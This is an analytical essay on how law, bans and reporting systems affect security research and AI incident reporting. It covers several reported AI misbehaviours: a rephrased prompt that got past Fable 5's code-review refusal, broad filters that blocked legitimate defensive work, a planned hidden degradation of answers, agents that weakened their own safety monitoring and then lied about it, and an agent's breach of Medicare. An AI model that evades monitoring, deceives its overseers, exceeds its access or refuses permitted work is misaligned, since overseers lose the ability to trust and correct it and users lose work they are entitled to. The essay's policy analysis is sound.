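Bug bounty programmes can also restrict what researchers publish. Schneier on Security's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025) summarises a conference talk by Kendra Albert, who argued that disclosure agreements silence researchers while letting companies leave vulnerabilities unfixed. When a researcher accepts a bounty on those terms, the statistics record a successful report, even if the public never learns of the flaw and the company never fixes it.

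### How much work the law costs

There is good evidence that threats are common among researchers who publish vulnerabilities. Surveys published nine years apart found many who had been threatened, and both sets of interviews describe similar disputes. It is also well established that legal fear has ended some projects and kept some findings from vendors. Researchers reported this in all four studies, often giving specific reasons, such as an employer who would not pay for a lawsuit.

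The amount of research lost is unknown because the surveys counted people rather than tests. A quarter of the 2017 participants had dropped or changed at least one project out of fear, but each of them may have done so for one project in fifty or for every ambitious one. Park and Thomas collected information on 130 projects and incidents, but their participants had experienced legal risk, so these projects are not typical.

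Even an exact count of abandoned tests would not show how much was lost. Many tests find nothing, and another researcher may find the same flaw a month later, so users lose only a month. If an attacker finds it first, the damage may be enormous. Estimating the loss requires knowing how often each of these happens, which none of the four studies tried to measure. They also did not survey would-be attackers about whether the same laws had stopped them, so they cannot show whether the laws prevent more harm than they cause.

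## Account bans, model refusals and the reporting of AI flaws by outsiders

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can close a researcher's account or make the model refuse her requests without going to court, and she may then lose a tool that her other projects depend on. A ban would harm her much less than a prosecution, but it is also much more likely. By contrast, a company that makes door locks can do little to stop a researcher from testing a lock she has bought, apart from sending her a lawyer's letter.

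### What seven developers allowed in 2024

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The terms that prohibited bypassing safeguards generally also let the developer close an account without giving a reason. The group found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

Some of the companies ran bug bounties and promised not to sue participants, but these promises mostly covered conventional security problems, such as getting into somebody else's account. A researcher who got a chatbot to produce hate speech usually had no such protection. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the group's paper, so leaving that research out may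 have been an oversight.

The group knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, most often Midjourney. It withheld most details to protect the researchers, so others cannot check or count the cases. Suspended users got no refunds, which could cost them hundreds of dollars, and a ban could extend to their credit card and email address. But the group acknowledged that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

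Researchers concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download and test without an account that Meta could close. Fear of bans may explain the use of Llama 2, but researchers may also have chosen it because a downloaded model doesn't change between experiments and they can examine its internals. The group's discussions also suggested that many researchers tried a type of test only after somebody else had, and then copied that person's limits. This fits Penney's theory that people who are unsure of the rules do what others seem to consider acceptable.

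Some companies offered special access to approved researchers. The group had a strong impression that knowing an OpenAI employee helped, and some applicants to such programmes never heard back. Either favouritism or a backlog could explain the silence. All these impressions came from people who had chosen to do safety research, so they exclude anyone the rules had put off entirely.

An open letter that same month asked companies to protect outside testers from lawsuits and bans. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six members of the group, reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed it. The signatures show wide support for the proposal, but signers need not have abandoned a test themselves. Many AI companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. The brief describes their progress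 more than a year later as uneven and reports that none of the seven developers fully protected outside research.

### Reporting channels in 2026

The leading developers now have more ways to receive reports of AI flaws. In the 2026 *FLARE-AI* paper, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Six of them show how much the rules vary.

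| Reporting system | Accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes |
| Google's reward programme for AI | Vulnerabilities | 8 or 9 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | 6 to 9 | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | Yes |

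A researcher can easily choose the wrong reporting channel. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three under its reward programme, and it directs reports about forbidden content to a different channel. OpenAI may have more than one form for the same problem.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic added a channel for researchers to report ways of getting past the cybersecurity safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also publishes Claude's system prompts and does not try to stop people from extracting them, so it could hardly accuse a researcher of stealing one. For other companies' models, it remains legally unclear whether extracting a system prompt counts as theft.

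Companies can also adopt a standard safe harbor promise for AI testing that HackerOne introduced in January 2026, which includes limited exemptions from their terms of service, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). The promise covers tests of a company's own AI systems, but not the use of an AI model to test somebody else's computers, which became the more contentious kind of testing in 2026.

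### From a state law to a refused request

Suppose a hospital signs a contract with a penetration tester, someone who attacks a client's network with permission to find its weaknesses. The tester finds a flaw in the hospital's appointment system. To prove the danger to the hospital's managers, he asks an AI model to write a program that exploits the flaw, but the model refuses.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, disclose.io's August 2026 analysis, traces how a state law might unintentionally contribute to that refusal. It covers ten bills in seven states, four of which had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The laws require large developers to write a safety framework, a document that sets out how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and most of the bills count cyberattacks among those risks. A developer then has to show that it has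 reduced the risk, and one way is to use a filter that blocks requests about hacking. The filter receives the hospital tester's request but not his contract, and most of the laws give the developer no reason to ask for the contract. Connecticut's law, however, excludes authorised access from its definition of a cyberattack.

The laws mostly concern enormous harm. Michigan's bill applies to risks of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, and California's law sets the casualty threshold at 50. An authorised test of a hospital's appointment system would fall far below these thresholds. Disclose.io replies that developers guard against any capability that could in theory lead to such a disaster, including the one the tester asks for. That is plausible, since a company must decide whether its model should write an exploit before knowing how many people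 the exploit will harm.

Disclose.io calls the chain from these laws to model refusals an inference, because no law orders a developer to refuse such requests. It adds that AI companies refused to help with hacking before legislators drafted any of these bills. In its view, the laws give existing filters a legal justification and bring them to the attention of company boards. This is a much weaker claim than saying the laws cause refusals.

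The timing also weakens the claim. Of the four laws, only California's was in force when complaints about Fable 5's refusals began in June 2026. These developers' duties under Connecticut's law began in October, and those under the New York and Illinois laws begin in January 2027. California's law also applies poorly to the tester's work, because it concerns attacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and he directs every step. It would apply better if he let an AI agent scan the network overnight.

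A developer would have good reasons to filter such requests without any state law. It does not want criminals to use its model against a hospital, or the bad press that would follow. To test what the laws add, researchers could send the same requests to the same models before and after January 2027. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller companies could serve as a comparison. If refusals rose at the large developers but not at the small ones, the evidence that the law caused the increase would be much stronger.

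### The complaints about Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Security professionals complained immediately. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that IT and security workers wrote online that they couldn't get the model to do basic defensive tasks. The experts who asked the government to lift its export controls called the safeguards "a source of humor" on launch day.

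Jokes and social media posts are weak evidence, because people rarely post about requests that went through. The best-documented refusal comes from the research paper that led to the export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the paper to Amazon researchers. Katie Moussouris, who read it, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted, and asked it to "review the code for security issues". It refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, after several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

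Moussouris is not neutral, since she runs a company that helps others manage vulnerabilities, she signed the letter against the controls, and Anthropic gave her the paper. But Anthropic also says that the bypass gave the researchers only routine defensive work, which the safeguards block as a precaution. It adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

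Anthropic also made clear that it meant to refuse professionals. When it restored the model, it published a list of what the classifiers block, which included penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties as well as plainly criminal activities such as writing ransomware. Anthropic expected to keep blocking this security work until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors", so the refusal of the hospital's tester would have been deliberate.

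There is a reasonable case for the policy, because attackers and honest testers ask the same questions and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Critics answer that attackers can use other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, both of which found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. That argument is strong for simple code review and weaker for advanced attacks. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who led the open letter, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. If he is right, Fable's safeguards withhold a capability that attackers could not easily get from another company, which may justify refusing some honest testers.

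Government pressure then made the filter stricter. The controls were imposed under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to a congressional letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). While they were in force, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and a lower-quality answer from an older model, Opus 4.8.

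This is the clearest documented case of legal pressure leading to refusals of legitimate work. But the government had forced a company to withdraw its main product, which is much harsher pressure than a duty to write a safety framework. The filter was also strict before the government stepped in. Moussouris predicts in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that all American developers will now feel pressure to adopt oversensitive filters so that the government doesn't single them out. She offers no evidence that any had done so, though developers may well reason this way.

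The affair may also have made researchers less eager to report. The Amazon team found a weakness in a safeguard, and within days of the model's release every user had lost access to it. An independent researcher with a similar finding might worry that reporting it would take a useful tool away from her colleagues, even if she has no legal fears. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses, partly so that companies and governments can discuss such reports in the same terms. A bypass that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest of five ratings. If governments adopted the scale, a report like Amazon's would be much less likely to trigger an emergency.

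However, the draft also counts how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A bypass that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on that measure, and one that is already public gets the full score. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but it means that a researcher raises the official severity of her own finding by publishing it. If officials restrict models according to these scores, she may feel responsible for a restriction.

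### Limits the user cannot see

AI researchers also objected to a passage in the system card for Fable 5, the document in which Anthropic sets out the model's tests and limits. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes the passage: Fable would recognise requests related to developing the most advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. The critics included open-source researchers and AI safety experts who usually side with the company, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic apologised within days and decided to make these limits visible.

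A hidden limit on a model's answers is worse for research than a refusal. A tester can record a refusal, but if she gets a deliberately poor answer, she may conclude that the model can't do the task. She may then publish a false result that leads readers to underestimate the model. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that outsiders testing a company's model often couldn't tell whether a filter, the model or the website had cut an answer short.

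### Access for approved testers

Anthropic's main answer to the complaints is to give trusted users a less restricted version. *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) describes this as separating access from capability, because the restricted and less restricted products contain the same model. In April 2026, Anthropic released an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, only to defenders and suppliers of critical software in Project Glasswing, which had about 200 members according to SC Media. In June, it gave a small group of them Mythos 5.

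The arrangement suits a large bank or software company, whose identity Anthropic can check and which has a lot to lose by misusing the model. It does little for the hospital's tester if he works alone. Moussouris expects most organisations will never qualify. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, criticised the open letter on related grounds, pointing out that most defenders would still lack Mythos's abilities after the government lifted its controls. The government also had a say in who got access, and on 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations while Anthropic was still negotiating for its other partners, including the foreign ones.

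Needing a company's approval also makes researchers less independent, because those who rely on its goodwill for access have a reason to choose uncontroversial subjects and soften their conclusions. Longpre and colleagues raised this concern in 2024, and it applies most to people who test the company's own model. It affects the hospital's tester less, since she only wants a good tool. Disclose.io asks developers to publish what "vetted" means, so that researchers without an institutional affiliation can try to qualify. Draft guidance from NIST recommends support for vetted outside researchers, but the agency had not finished it by August 2026.

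A developer can also make its filter more precise, which helps people who would never get through a vetting process. Fable 5's first biology filter was very broad, and Moussouris mocked it for blocking a question about the flatulence of bees. Anthropic later spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules, with advice from outside experts, to let more harmless questions through. It had launched with a broad filter because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Some refusals that look like permanent policy may therefore result from a hurried release. Cybersecurity requests are probably harder to sort than biology questions, because an authorised attack and a criminal one can require identical code.

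### Fear and inconvenience as reasons not to report

A researcher who gets past these obstacles and finds a flaw may still not report it, because she fears a lawsuit or a ban or because reporting is too much trouble. These reasons call for different remedies. A promise not to sue may reassure researchers who fear a lawsuit, but those put off by the trouble of reporting need a form that is short and easy to find.

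The *FLARE-AI* paper provides most of the evidence that reporting flaws is inconvenient. Besides comparing the 12 systems, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had four required fields, while the form of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had as many as 20. A bypass often works on several companies' models, and companies seldom share reports with competitors, so a researcher who wants to alert them all has to fill in a different form for each. Several researchers with such a flaw asked the group where to send it.

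Researchers who fear legal action may want to report flaws anonymously, but only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports (Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's). If the flaw is in a hosted chatbot, anonymity may not hide the reporter from the company, because a useful report includes the prompts and the company may be able to search its records for the account that sent them. Anonymity therefore protects better against exposure to third parties than against a ban.

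Only the AI Incident Database gives guidance about sexual images of children on the form itself, although Google directs people to a separate route for reporting illegal content. Without such guidance, a tester may attach an illegal picture by mistake, or report nothing for fear of doing so. FLARE-AI, the group's own form, asks about this material in its first step. It directs anyone who answers yes to the proper authorities and does not let them continue with the ordinary report.

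Longpre and colleagues think that having to fill in several forms probably reduces reporting, but they did not measure how many flaws go unreported or why. Their consultation was also better suited to finding inconvenience than fear. In some sessions, security researchers tested the new form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and they pointed out unclear terms and missing options. People too frightened to report a flaw are unlikely to volunteer for such sessions.

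Still, other evidence suggests that inconvenience strongly affects whether researchers report what they find. The group observed that many people post bypasses on social media instead of reporting them. Someone who feared a lawsuit would be unlikely to do that under their own name, though a pseudonym would make it safer. Akgul and colleagues' bug hunters also ranked slow replies as a much bigger problem than legal threats, although most of them worked with companies that had invited reports. Fear may deter researchers more at an earlier stage, when they decide what to test.

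Longpre and colleagues plan to study whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports. The result will be hard to interpret because the form both saves a researcher work, by letting her notify many organisations with one submission, and reduces her exposure, by letting her write and download a report without giving her name or storing anything on a server. If the number of reports rises and most of the new reporters sign theirs, the old forms were probably a bigger obstacle than the risk of exposure.

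## Whether fear of liability keeps AI companies and their staff from reporting incidents

A company that discovers a flaw has already done damage has to decide whom to tell. If it reports to a regulator, customers and shareholders may use the report as evidence in a lawsuit, and the regulator may open an investigation. A client whose data leaked may complain that the report broke a promise of confidentiality. Saying nothing avoids these risks as long as nobody finds out, but it can be an offence if the law requires a report or if somebody has worked to hide the incident.

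Suppose reporting would cost the company 10 million in lawsuits and lost customers (all figures here are invented). If it stays silent and the incident comes out anyway, it pays the same 10 million plus a penalty for the silence. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if the incident is likely enough to come out. The last two rows of the table assume a shield, a legal protection that stops others from using the report against the company, which cuts the cost of reporting to 2 million.

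| Cost of reporting | Penalty for silence | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 million | 91% |
| 10 million | 30 million | 25% |
| 2 million | 1 million | 18% |
| 2 million | 30 million | 5% |

In this example, a shield encourages reporting slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in the penalty does. But some of the 8 million the shield saves the company would have gone to people the incident harmed. The calculation also covers only incidents the company knows about. If the law punishes a company for hiding what it has discovered, its managers have a reason to search less thoroughly for incidents.

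### Uber and the hidden breach

In October 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, over a breach that the company had kept secret for a year. Judge McKeown (2025) sets out the facts in *USA v. Sullivan*, the appeals court opinion upholding the verdict. In 2014 a hacker found a login key in publicly visible code online and downloaded data on tens of thousands of Uber drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began to investigate. Uber hired Sullivan in 2015, and he testified to the FTC about how the company encrypted its data. In October 2016 hackers found another key in much the same way and took the unencrypted names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

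Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan's team tracked down the hackers, and Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the break-in as research. Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC that the stored data was encrypted. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach.

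The jury found Sullivan guilty of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, the crime of knowing about a felony and concealing it. According to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, he received three years' probation. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case, according to its *Order List* (2026) for 29 June.

Sullivan's lawyers, Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026), argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that he was convicted of "doing his job". They say that 31 other employees knew of the incident as it unfolded, including the chief executive and two company lawyers, one of whom managed the FTC case, and that deciding what to disclose was the legal department's task. They also quote the trial judge, who refused to send Sullivan to prison and called the payment and the agreement "part of the ability to solve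 the problem".

The charges against Uber's security chief required more than a failure to report a breach. Misprision requires an active step to conceal the felony, so staying silent is not enough. The obstruction charge depended on an investigation already under way into the same kind of weakness, and Uber admitted that it had a duty to tell the FTC. The lawyers' best point is that prosecutors charged only one of the many people who shared in the decision. That could well frighten other security chiefs, but the fear would push them to report breaches or to make the legal department put its advice in writing.

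The ruling causes more difficulty for bug bounties. Sullivan argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. The court held that a company cannot make a break-in lawful by giving permission afterwards. If an honest tester goes beyond what a programme allows, the company can decline to sue her, but prosecutors could still charge her. A cautious manager might therefore hesitate to pay her, although honest testers do not normally take 600,000 people's data, as the hackers in Sullivan's case did.

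### SolarWinds and the security chief's own warnings

The fear that honesty creates liability comes mostly from another case, the one against the software company SolarWinds. In December 2020 SolarWinds announced that hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, had planted malicious code in its product Orion. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, sued the company and Timothy Brown, its chief information security officer. Downes, Friedlander and colleagues (2024), in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*, note that the SEC had never charged someone in that job individually over cybersecurity.

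The SEC drew much of its evidence from inside the company, comparing public statements about security with presentations and messages in which Brown and his colleagues had pointed out weaknesses. In a brief for security chiefs and their organisations, the law firm Cooley (2024) warned that such a case would lead people to stop writing things down. "Cybersecurity professionals should not have to consult lawyers before sending an email," it argued. It added that companies might also stop running routine security assessments for fear of finding something the SEC would say they had to publish.

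In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. The SEC had faulted the company for writing in a filing, two days after learning of the attack, that it was still investigating whether hackers had exploited the weakness. The judge thought the filing had told investors the bad news plainly, and he declined to judge it in hindsight. He also found it ironic that the SEC accused Brown of hiding risks from senior managers while relying on evidence that he had repeatedly raised those risks with them.

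One claim survived, over a security statement on the company's website that described strict limits on employees' access and a strong password policy. The SEC alleged that Brown knew neither was true. An outside researcher had warned him that the password to one server, "solarwinds123", was publicly available. Cooley's *Federal Court Dismisses Bulk of SEC's Complaint Against SolarWinds in Cyberattack Case* says that what survived rested largely on alleged inconsistencies between internal communications and the public statement. The SEC dropped the case for good on 20 November 2025. According to its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), it did so "in the exercise of its discretion", and the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

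A company can avoid the surviving claim by not publishing descriptions of its security that it knows to be false, which is a reasonable demand. But the security chief often doesn't control the website, and if he can't get a false statement corrected, the easiest way to protect himself is to write less in his own emails. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared this. Cooley's brief asserted that the case had "probably" already discouraged some discussion, but nobody has counted the warnings that went unwritten, and the brief's signatories had an obvious interest in the result.

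### The duties to report

Legislators have written laws that require AI developers to report incidents, and these laws differ in how much they protect those who report. The table compares the two most detailed AI laws with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), a US law on cyberattacks.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Confidentiality | Use against the reporter |
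|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Exempt from public-records requests, but officials may pass reports on | No bar in the reporting section |
| Article 73, EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Authorities must protect trade secrets and confidential information | No bar in the article |
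| CIRCIA | Companies that run critical infrastructure | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests | Courts may not admit the report as evidence, and regulators generally may not base enforcement on it |

California's reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, lets officials send a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. So a developer that reports to California should expect its report to reach agencies that can take action against it. The deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and the developer may file a corrected report later. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report.

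The duty covers few incidents, however. A "critical safety incident" means, roughly, a catastrophe, a death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent breaks into a stranger's website and copies some records, the developer probably doesn't have to report it to California. Members of the public, including outside researchers, can file reports through the same channel, but officials don't have to read them.

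New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, which will bind large developers from January 2027, resemble California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's reporting deadline as 72 hours and its maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who reads the logs makes a hidden incident more likely to be discovered, and in the first table a higher chance of discovery can matter more than a larger fine.

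A 72-hour deadline also has a drawback. Three days after an incident, a company often doesn't know what happened, and a regulator may later attack an early statement as misleading, as the SolarWinds case showed. The right to correct a report helps, and the EU's AI Act goes a little further by allowing an incomplete first report.

Article 73 of that Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, so the article will have little practical effect before then. Since August 2025, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay", though the Act sets no number of days.

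Companies in Britain cannot yet know who will have to report AI security incidents, how quickly, or whether officials could use a report against them. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October 2026 to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers will set the details through secondary legislation after consulting industry. The government also plans to restrict international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance. Because that alliance includes the United States, the restriction may not reassure developers worried about American lawsuits.

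### Shields for sharing threat information

The main US legal protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, covers companies that share information voluntarily. It bars lawsuits against a company for sharing "cyber threat indicators" as the Act prescribes, which includes removing irrelevant personal data. It also exempts the information from public-records laws, protects competitors who cooperate from antitrust claims, and limits how regulators can use the information in enforcement.

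The shield covers the sharing of information but not the security failure that the information reveals, so a customer whose data leaked can still sue over the leak. It also covers only some information about AI. The Act's definition of an indicator includes vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control, which would cover a way of making an AI agent leak its user's files. But a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent does not threaten a computer system, and a company that shared it with a competitor might have no protection under the Act.

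The Act was temporary, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a dispute over government funding. Congress revived it in November for a few weeks and later extended it to 30 September 2026. A company that relies on the Act therefore has to check whether it is in force on the day it shares something. Businesses had warned that sharing would collapse without the Act's liability protection, but the protection has not guaranteed sharing. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that traffic through the government's automated sharing system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the Act was in force, mainly because one large federal participant stopped contributing.

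The uncertainty also applies to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Trump administration set up in 2026 to collect, check and prioritise software vulnerabilities found by AI. Mondaq advises companies to work out whether the 2015 Act covers what they do there and, if it doesn't, to look for protection in the terms of participation or in government policy. It is unclear who pays if a hospital installs a fix distributed through Gold Eagle and its systems go down. Mondaq lists deploying defensive measures among the protected activities, but the Act's liability section covers only monitoring and sharing. Gold Eagle does not take reports of actual incidents, which still go through existing channels.

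Legislators can require incident reports and also protect those who file them, as they did in CIRCIA, though its reporting duty starts only once the government's cybersecurity agency has issued a final rule. In Germany, a company must tell the authorities about a personal data breach, but they may use the notification to fine the company only if it consents. California could have added a similar clause to SB 53. Officials could still have learned from the incident reports, but the attorney general would have had to build any case from other evidence.

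### What aviation and medicine can show

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about altitude. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it within their airline, but the warning never reached the airline whose plane crashed.

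The American aviation regulator responded by inviting confidential reports, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the regulator handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA removes names before anyone else sees a report. A pilot who files within ten days of an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension, as long as the violation involved no crime or accident. The system has collected more than two million reports.

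In 2001 Denmark passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected the reporters from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year. Of all the figures in this field, this increase most strongly suggests that fear had been suppressing reports. But the law made all three changes at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed, and many of the new reports may have been about trivial events.

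Legal protection can also let a company report a violation without stopping it. American airlines that disclose their own violations and correct them can normally avoid a fine. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 planes, then kept flying them for days, and an official at the regulator accepted the disclosure anyway. Two inspectors took the matter to Congress, and the airline eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. Legal protection for AI companies would similarly need to require that the company has stopped the harm, and someone would have to be willing to check.

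A 2005 American law made certain safety reports from hospitals to specialised organisations confidential and kept them out of most lawsuits. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation and that nearly all of those found it valuable. But in 2017 Florida's highest court held that the federal law did not cover incident records that Florida itself required hospitals to keep. AI developers could face the same problem if a federal law protected one report and a state law required another.

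Hospitals also provide evidence that fear is not always the main obstacle to reporting. In 2012 the same inspector general reported that hospitals' internal systems had captured only 14% of the events in which care had harmed patients on federal insurance. In 62% of all the events, staff had not recognised that they should report what happened, so a legal shield would not have helped. AI companies may have the same problem, because engineers who see an agent do something odd may regard it as a bug rather than an incident.

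Openness about errors may not even increase liability. From the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals admitted their errors to patients and offered compensation where it was due. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient visits. The study that reported these figures had no control group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy can't explain the whole drop. Still, the hospitals avoided the large increase in lawsuits that their lawyers would have had reason to expect.

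These fields differ from AI in ways that probably matter. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, which gives them a personal reason to report near misses. Flights are also similar enough that lessons from one apply easily to others, while AI incidents vary more. The aviation system protects individuals from losing their licences, whereas an AI company mostly fears lawsuits, competitors and new regulation.

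### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI has published a surprising amount about its own failures. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported a total of 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that four days later the company described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

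Few of these cases seem to fit California's definition of a critical safety incident, and none involved a known catastrophe, so OpenAI apparently published most of them without a legal duty. This is evidence that fear of liability does not silence AI companies completely, but it is weaker than the number of cases suggests. According to Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) in *EFF to Lawmakers*, many of the reports about American AI labs followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that incident drew attention, OpenAI may have expected other cases to come out anyway. The list of 19 published cases also doesn't show how many remain unpublished.

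The Medicare case is harder to excuse. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

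Fear of liability, concern for reputation and slow detection could each explain such a delay. Evidence of what OpenAI knew, and when, would help to distinguish them. If it discovered the breach only in September, it had nothing to disclose before then, and neither liability nor reputation would explain the delay. Slow detection is plausible because companies often learn of an intrusion from somebody else. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues also conclude from the published investigations that stronger isolation of the model and better monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face incident, and weak monitoring delays detection too. If OpenAI knew in June, liability or reputation becomes a much more likely explanation.

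There is direct evidence that fear of legal consequences and fear of bad publicity have both influenced a large technology company. In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data. It fixed the bug and said nothing until October, when *The Wall Street Journal* revealed an internal memo in which Google's lawyers and policy staff had warned that disclosure would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest" and comparisons with Facebook, then in the middle of a scandal. Google answered that it had found no sign of misuse and could not tell which users to inform. Shareholders sued, and the Supreme Court let the case go ahead in March 2022 (Reuters, *U.S. Supreme Court spurns Google bid to avoid shareholder lawsuit*, 2022). Google later settled for $350 million. In the memo, the lawyers and policy staff were at least as worried about publicity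 as about legal penalties, so a liability shield alone might not have changed the decision.

Investors may also punish companies for hiding cyberattacks. The accounting researchers Amir, Levi and Livne found that companies' share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when an attack they had withheld came to light, compared with 0.7% when they disclosed the attack themselves. Companies probably withhold the worst attacks, which would explain part of the difference.

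Data breach law also helps explain the Australian delay. Australia requires the organisation that holds personal data to notify people of a serious breach. Here the government held the data but did not know about the breach. The developer of the agent that had broken in was in the best position to know. Existing law was written for human intruders, who are not expected to report themselves, and Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues want new legislation to concentrate on such gaps. A duty to tell the victim promptly would be simple to write, but it would require the developer to admit to an intrusion, so legislators would have to decide whether the admission could be used in court.

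### Employees who know

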